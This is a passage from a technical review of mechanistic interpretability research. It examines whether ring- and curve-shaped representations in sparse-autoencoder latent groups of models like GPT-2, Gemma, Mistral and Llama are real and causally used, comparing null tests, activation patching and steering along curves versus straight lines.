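Shortest-path distances, which Isomap uses, helped only a little, probably because one link across the circle can destroy the loop. Adding ten random links to the graph of a noisy circle changed these distances drastically but hardly changed the effective resistance.

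Both random-walk distances recovered the circle in 50 dimensions at noise levels where straight-line distances failed. They also did best overall on six gene-activity datasets with known cycles, and they correctly found no loop on a sphere. But they needed dense sampling to do well on a torus, and there is no proof that they work. Some persistent loops in the biological data were also implausible. Damrich and colleagues therefore advise tracing which points lie on a loop before interpreting it. For a group of latents, this means reading the labels of the latents along the loop.

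### Whether the order predicts new labels

A shape most convincingly represents a concept when it predicts labels that were not used to find it. Many groups of latents fail this test at first because researchers choose, for example, latents that respond to month names and then colour the plot by month. This choice ensures that the months appear in the plot, but not that they appear in order. The points for "winter" and "weekend" in the rings that Engels and colleagues found are better evidence, because "winter" lies between the expected months and "weekend" between the expected days.

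When the labels are years, one can choose the latents and fit a curve using only some of the years, then predict the others from their positions. Leaving out every second year makes the test too easy, because any smooth curve places 1951 between 1950 and 1952. Leaving out all of the 1950s tests whether the curve continues through the missing decade in the right place. Distance along the graph, which Modell and colleagues used to order GPT-2's years, can serve as the prediction. Their logarithmic scale for those distances still needs a test of this kind on another model. Shuffled labels are a suitable null here because the claim is only that position predicts the label.

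An axis may put many years in the predicted order only because it tracks how common each number is, since recent years appear more often in text than earlier ones. Ages and temperatures raise a similar problem because larger numbers can have more digits. Comparing values that are equally common and equally long would show whether the order remains.

The table matches the main artefacts to the checks that can expose them.

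| Artefact | Symptom | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance pattern | A ring whose labels are in no order | Score matched null groups in the same way |
| Selection | One striking plot from a search of hundreds | Repeat the whole search on null data, then plot new text |
| Harmonics | An arch, or a loop for a concept with two ends | Compare the distance between the ends with that of random open curves |
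| Overlap in a PCA plot | Distant values share a position | Measure their distance in the full cloud |
| Short-circuit in the graph | The shape changes suddenly with the number of neighbours | Look for links between values that are far apart |
| Tear or cluster made by UMAP | A gap that moves with the seed or starting layout | Measure the gap in the full cloud |
| Curve broken by the SAE | About as many clusters as latents | Project the full activations, and see whether a second SAE moves the gaps |
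| Missing latents | Part of the range is absent or collapses towards the origin | Look for the missing values in the full activation vectors |
| Loop hidden by noise | Labels in cyclic order but no persistent loop | Repeat the loop search with effective resistance |
| Confounding variable | The order also follows word frequency or length | Compare values matched for frequency and length |

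## Does the model use the shape?

A ring of months can pass every null test and still have no effect on the model's output. Later layers respond to only some aspects of an activation vector, and the ring may lie in directions that don't affect them. The ring may also be a by-product of the text, since Prieto and colleagues found the same ring in word records without using a network.

GPT-2 small has rings that it doesn't use for calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave it problems such as "Two days from Monday is". It solved 8 of 49 weekday problems and 10 of 144 month problems, close to the 7 and 12 expected from guessing. GPT-2 may still use the rings for something else. Engels and colleagues also cite Hanna and colleagues, who found that the numbers from 0 to 100 lie on a U-shaped curve and concluded that the curve was not causal.

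Showing that a model uses a shape requires evidence about its outputs. A prediction test checks whether a point's position on the shape predicts the model's next-token probabilities. An intervention changes the position while the model runs and checks whether the output changes to match. Prediction is weaker evidence, because position can correlate with the output without causing it. A group of latents that fires on recipes will predict the word "oven" even if the model computes that word from another part of the activation vector.

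### Mixtures and the tiling artifact

Levinson ran both kinds of test on latent groups in Gemma-2-9B, looking for groups that represent a belief. For example, a model may be unsure whether a text is in the first, second or third person. It could store a probability for each, and since the three add up to 1, the possible beliefs fill a triangle:

p = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 and no weight below zero

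Each corner v stands for certainty about one option. The weights w, called barycentric coordinates, give the position of p in the triangle. Earlier studies found such shapes in small transformers trained on artificial sequences with known hidden states.

About 68 of the SAE's 16,384 latents were active on a typical token at layer 20. Levinson clustered the decoder directions once into 512 groups and once into 768, then used a neural network called AANet to fit shapes with two to seven corners to the group reconstructions. Triangles fitted 11 of the 13 groups that passed the screen, and tetrahedra fitted the other two. The three null groups that passed the screen went through the same tests.

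A triangle can fit a group of latents that doesn't represent a mixture. If three latents fire one at a time, the reconstructions lie along three rays, and a triangle with a corner on each ray fits them well. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact, meaning that the latents cover different regions of a variable and together look like a mixture. The term can mislead, because Bhalla and colleagues consider tiling a normal way for an SAE to cover a real manifold. For example, someone looking for manifolds would count six latents that tile a circle of hues as a real finding, though they would be an artifact in a search for beliefs.

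### Does position predict the next token?

Levinson reasons that if a group merely tiles a variable, its best single latent should predict the output as well as the barycentric coordinates do. To test this, Levinson took the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most and fit linear models to predict each token's log-probability, first from the coordinates and then from each latent alone. The models were scored by R², the share of variance explained, on held-out inputs. A group passed if the coordinates beat the best latent on significantly more of the 50 tokens than expected by chance.

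Levinson ran the test separately on inputs near the corners and on inputs in the interior, where a mixture should matter most. Three groups passed near the corners and four in the interior. Two passed both, which makes five in all:

| Group | Latents | Tokens won near corners | Tokens won in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 (word type) | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 (complexity of syntax) | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
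| 512_471 (grammatical person and complexity) | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 512_504 (role in the sentence) | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 768_596 (grammatical person) | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Three null groups | 17, 47 and 51 | 0% to 22% | 0% | 0.150 to 0.358 |

According to the results table and main text, no null group passed, but according to the table's caption, one passed in the interior. The discrepancy matters because there are only three null groups. If the caption is right, one of them (33%) passed, compared with 38% of the real groups. Even if none passed, the contrast is weak, because if five passes were spread at random over all 16 groups, there would be a 29% chance that none fell in a null group.

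The p-values, several of them below 10⁻¹⁵, are weaker evidence than they look because they treat the 50 tokens as independent. All 50 predictions use the same inputs, and many of the probabilities probably rise and fall together. The p-values also measure only how consistently the coordinates give better predictions within one group, not how often a random group would do as well.

The test also favors the coordinates even when no states are mixed, because a triangle has two free coordinates and a single latent supplies only one number. Suppose a model has three separate, equally common states, and each activates its own latent at a fixed strength. A certain token has log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3 in the three states. The coordinates predict these values perfectly, with an R² of 1. A single latent can only separate one state from the other two, so its best R² is 0.75.

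Group 768_596 resembles this example. At each corner, a different latent supplies at least 97% of the group's activation. In the interior, the coordinates had an R² of about zero, compared with 0.09 for the best latent. Three separate states would explain these results better than a mixture.

The larger groups are harder to interpret. In 512_181, the coordinates predicted better than single latents on every token in both regions, with an average R² of 0.61 against 0.54 near the corners. But the group's 26 latents have unrelated labels, such as social privilege, data types in code and dietary treatments. Levinson acknowledges that the group may combine several distinctions, in which case the coordinates could predict better simply because they pool them. Comparing the coordinates with pairs of latents, or with all 26 together, would be fairer.

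The test was harder in one respect for two of the three null groups, which have about twice as many latents as the largest real group. Their coordinates had to outperform the best of 47 or 51 latents on every token, compared with the best of 4 to 26 in the real groups. Null groups of matching size would remove this difference.

### Null groups steer too

Levinson then tried to move the model from one corner to another. He used AANet to find a direction towards the target corner and added it to the activation vector at one of three strengths, at a single token or over a longer stretch of the output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written descriptions of the corners, and a second language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, judged whether each continuation matched the target's description. The steering score is the share of continuations that matched, for the best combination of strength and duration.

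Eight of the 13 real groups had corners distinct enough to test, and they scored from 0.118 to 0.419. The three null groups scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358, so the best null group scored higher than all but one of the real groups. That real group, 768_596, had the highest score, but a real group would come first 73% of the time even if real and null groups were equally steerable, because eight of the 11 groups tested were real.

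Five groups passed the prediction test, but only 768_596 underwent steering, because the other four had no usable descriptions. One of the three corners of 768_596 is what Levinson calls a phantom vertex. About 78% of the near-corner inputs lay near it, but the judge could rarely recognise them from the description. Steering between the other two corners succeeded 67% of the time in one direction and 43% in the other.

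The null results show that adding a vector can push a model towards a description even when the latents behind it are unrelated. Every latent direction has some effect, and a random group's corners also correspond to different kinds of text. Levinson measured the ratio of the divergence in next-token predictions between corners to the divergence within them. The ratio was above 1 for all 16 groups, and eight of the 13 real groups had lower ratios than every null group.

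### Patching the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether a model uses the weekday circle to solve problems such as "Two days from Monday is". If it does, moving the point for Monday to Friday's position should change the answer from Wednesday to Sunday. They ran the test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which, unlike GPT-2, can do calendar arithmetic reasonably well. Mistral solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems.

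The intervention works as follows:

1. Collect the activation vectors at the token that names the day, and keep their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these components to a circle on which the seven days are evenly spaced.
3. Replace the point for the original day with the ideal point for another day.
4. Set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the problems, so that no other copy of the original day can influence the answer.

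The outcome is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. A difference of −2 means the new answer is about seven times as likely as the original.

In early layers, patching the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a problem about a different day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, but that comparison is uneven because only the circle patch also replaced the rest of the vector with its average. The experiment shows that the plane of the circle carries enough information to determine the answer when nothing else identifies the day, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on that plane in normal use.

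Engels and colleagues also moved the point well inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This supports the idea that the model uses a position in a plane, but the result doesn't require a continuous circle. Suppose later layers compute seven scores, each equal to r cos(θ − θᵢ), where r and θ give the point's position and θᵢ is the angle for day i. The day with the nearest angle always gets the highest score, whatever the radius. Seven fixed directions in a plane would therefore give the same result, which fits the seven separate states that Gupta and colleagues describe.

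One version of the experiment used a latent group directly. Engels and colleagues fitted the circle in the plane where Mistral's weekday group had formed a ring. They compared it with a circle fitted to the principal components of layer 8, the layer on which they had trained the SAE:

| Source of the circle | Average logit difference at layer 8 | Same circle used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |
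| Trained probe | −2.58 | 0.029 |

At layer 8, the new answer was typically 7 times as likely as the original with the SAE plane and 13 times as likely with the probe. At layer 6, the probe had no useful effect, while the SAE plane worked slightly better than before. Because the SAE plane still works two layers away, it is less likely to be an accident of the 49 problems used for fitting.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that a shape found in a latent group matters to a computation, but it patched activation vectors and used the latents only to choose the plane. It also had no control that repeated the procedure with the plane of an unrelated group. Such a control would show how much of the effect comes from the choice of latents and how much from fitting a circle to labelled days.

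### Steering from one value to the next

Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B through the values of a concept in small steps. They applied PCA to activation vectors from layer 19 and kept enough components to explain 90% of the variance. They divided the range of each concept into five to ten bins, interpolated between the average positions of neighbouring bins, and added the resulting displacements to the activation vector of a prompt from the middle of the range. For temperature, they tracked the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning".

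The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order, which shows that the positions affect the output. But smoothness alone is weak evidence for a manifold, because a language model's output is a continuous function of its activations, and small changes to them usually have small effects. Bhalla and colleagues don't describe a comparison with a single straight line from one end to the other, or with an unrelated set of averages. For temperature, a straight line might have worked nearly as well.

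The shape may also explain why steering with single latents is often unreliable. Suppose six evenly spaced latents cover a circle of radius 1. If a point on the circle lies in one latent's direction, adding one unit of the next latent's direction turns the point by 30 degrees but also moves it out to 1.73 units from the centre. To stay on the circle, the first latent's activation has to fall as the next one's rises.

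### Curves compared with straight lines

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made the missing comparison. They gave Llama 3.1 8B addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each answer, they averaged the activation vectors at the last token of layer 28 and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the average output distributions, using the Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q:

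d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible outcome.

They first compared distances along the two curves, then steered the model from one value to another by two routes, one along the activation curve and one in a straight line. At 50 points on each route, they measured how far the output was from the curve of natural outputs. In the table, lower departures mean more natural outputs.

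| Task | Correlation with distance along the output curve: activation curve | Same: straight line | Departure when steering along the curve | Departure when steering along the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are less informative than they look, because Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order for letters and ages. If the averages for the 91 ages were all equally far apart, with no order, a curve drawn through them in numerical order would still have segments of about equal length, so distance along it would be nearly proportional to the difference in age. The same holds for the output curve, so the two distances would correlate almost perfectly.

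Steering is the better test of whether the model uses the shape. On the straight route, probability often jumped between values that are not neighbours, because the route passes far from the values in between. On a ring of seven days with radius 1, for example, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, far from every day. The route along the curve passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model should give those answers. But the model would give the same answers if it had only seven separate states and steering visited them in calendar order. A useful control would be to steer along straight segments joining neighbouring averages, because only a difference between those segments and the smooth curve would be evidence about the space between the days.

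Steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components of the prompt's activation vector, while steering along the line replaced the whole vector. Part of the curve's advantage may therefore come from keeping the prompt's context.

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a sequence of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages. Straight lines scored 0.23 to 0.42. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the search didn't use the curve. However, the score leaves out any deviation in directions the curve doesn't occupy. Layer 28 is also close to the end of the network, where activations and outputs should resemble each other anyway.

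In another experiment, they assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and showed the model long random walks between neighbouring words. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the row with little effect on the column, and steering along the other did the reverse. A single line can explain an ordered change along one coordinate more easily than it can explain separate control of two.

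Other studies provide similar evidence, with similar gaps. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that steering along a straight line pushed a model's predictions away from the family of distributions it was meant to produce, while steering along a fitted curve kept them closer. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fitted a curve to Llama 2 7B's representations of the release years of songs, films and books. Adding points from the curve to the activation vectors of 1,400 titles shifted the years the model gave towards the target, but Modell did not compare the curve with a straight line.

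In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find routes using only distances between outputs, without labels for individual prompts. On the same four tasks, their routes produced more natural outputs than the fitted activation curve for weekdays and months, but less natural ones for letters and ages, so following the curve is not always best. They acknowledge that this comparison is uneven too, because their method replaced the whole activation vector and the others changed only 64 components. They also don't claim that a true manifold exists, only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful for steering.

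### Testing the group itself

Except for Levinson's steering and the SAE plane of Engels and colleagues, these interventions used curves and averages from raw activation vectors. They show that a model can respond to positions in its activation space, but a group of latents may contain only part of the relevant shape, or a version that the SAE has split into pieces.

A direct test would exchange only the group's share of the activation vector:

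x′ = x − x̂ᴳ(x) + p

Here x̂ᴳ(x) is the group reconstruction for the current input and p is a point elsewhere on the group's shape. Everything else in x stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. For a group of month latents, p could be the average reconstruction for April, and the experiment would test whether the model now answers as if the prompt had named April.

The controls should match what the test is meant to show. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steers along a single direction, then repeats the intervention with random directions, scaled to change the activation vector by the same amount, to check whether any change of that size would have the same effect. For a latent group, the test should be repeated on null groups of the same size and firing rate, with changes of the same length. A route through the months in scrambled order would test whether calendar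 order matters, and a straight line between the same endpoints would test whether the curvature matters. If the line works as well as the curve, the model may be using a single direction, even though the cloud is curved.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a group that has no effect at one layer, on one token and in one task may still matter elsewhere. In the calendar problems, the day's identity moves to the last token around layers 15 to 17, so patching the original token after that has little effect. Modell's steering also weakened sharply after layer 15. The model may also keep other copies of the same information, which is why Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the vector.
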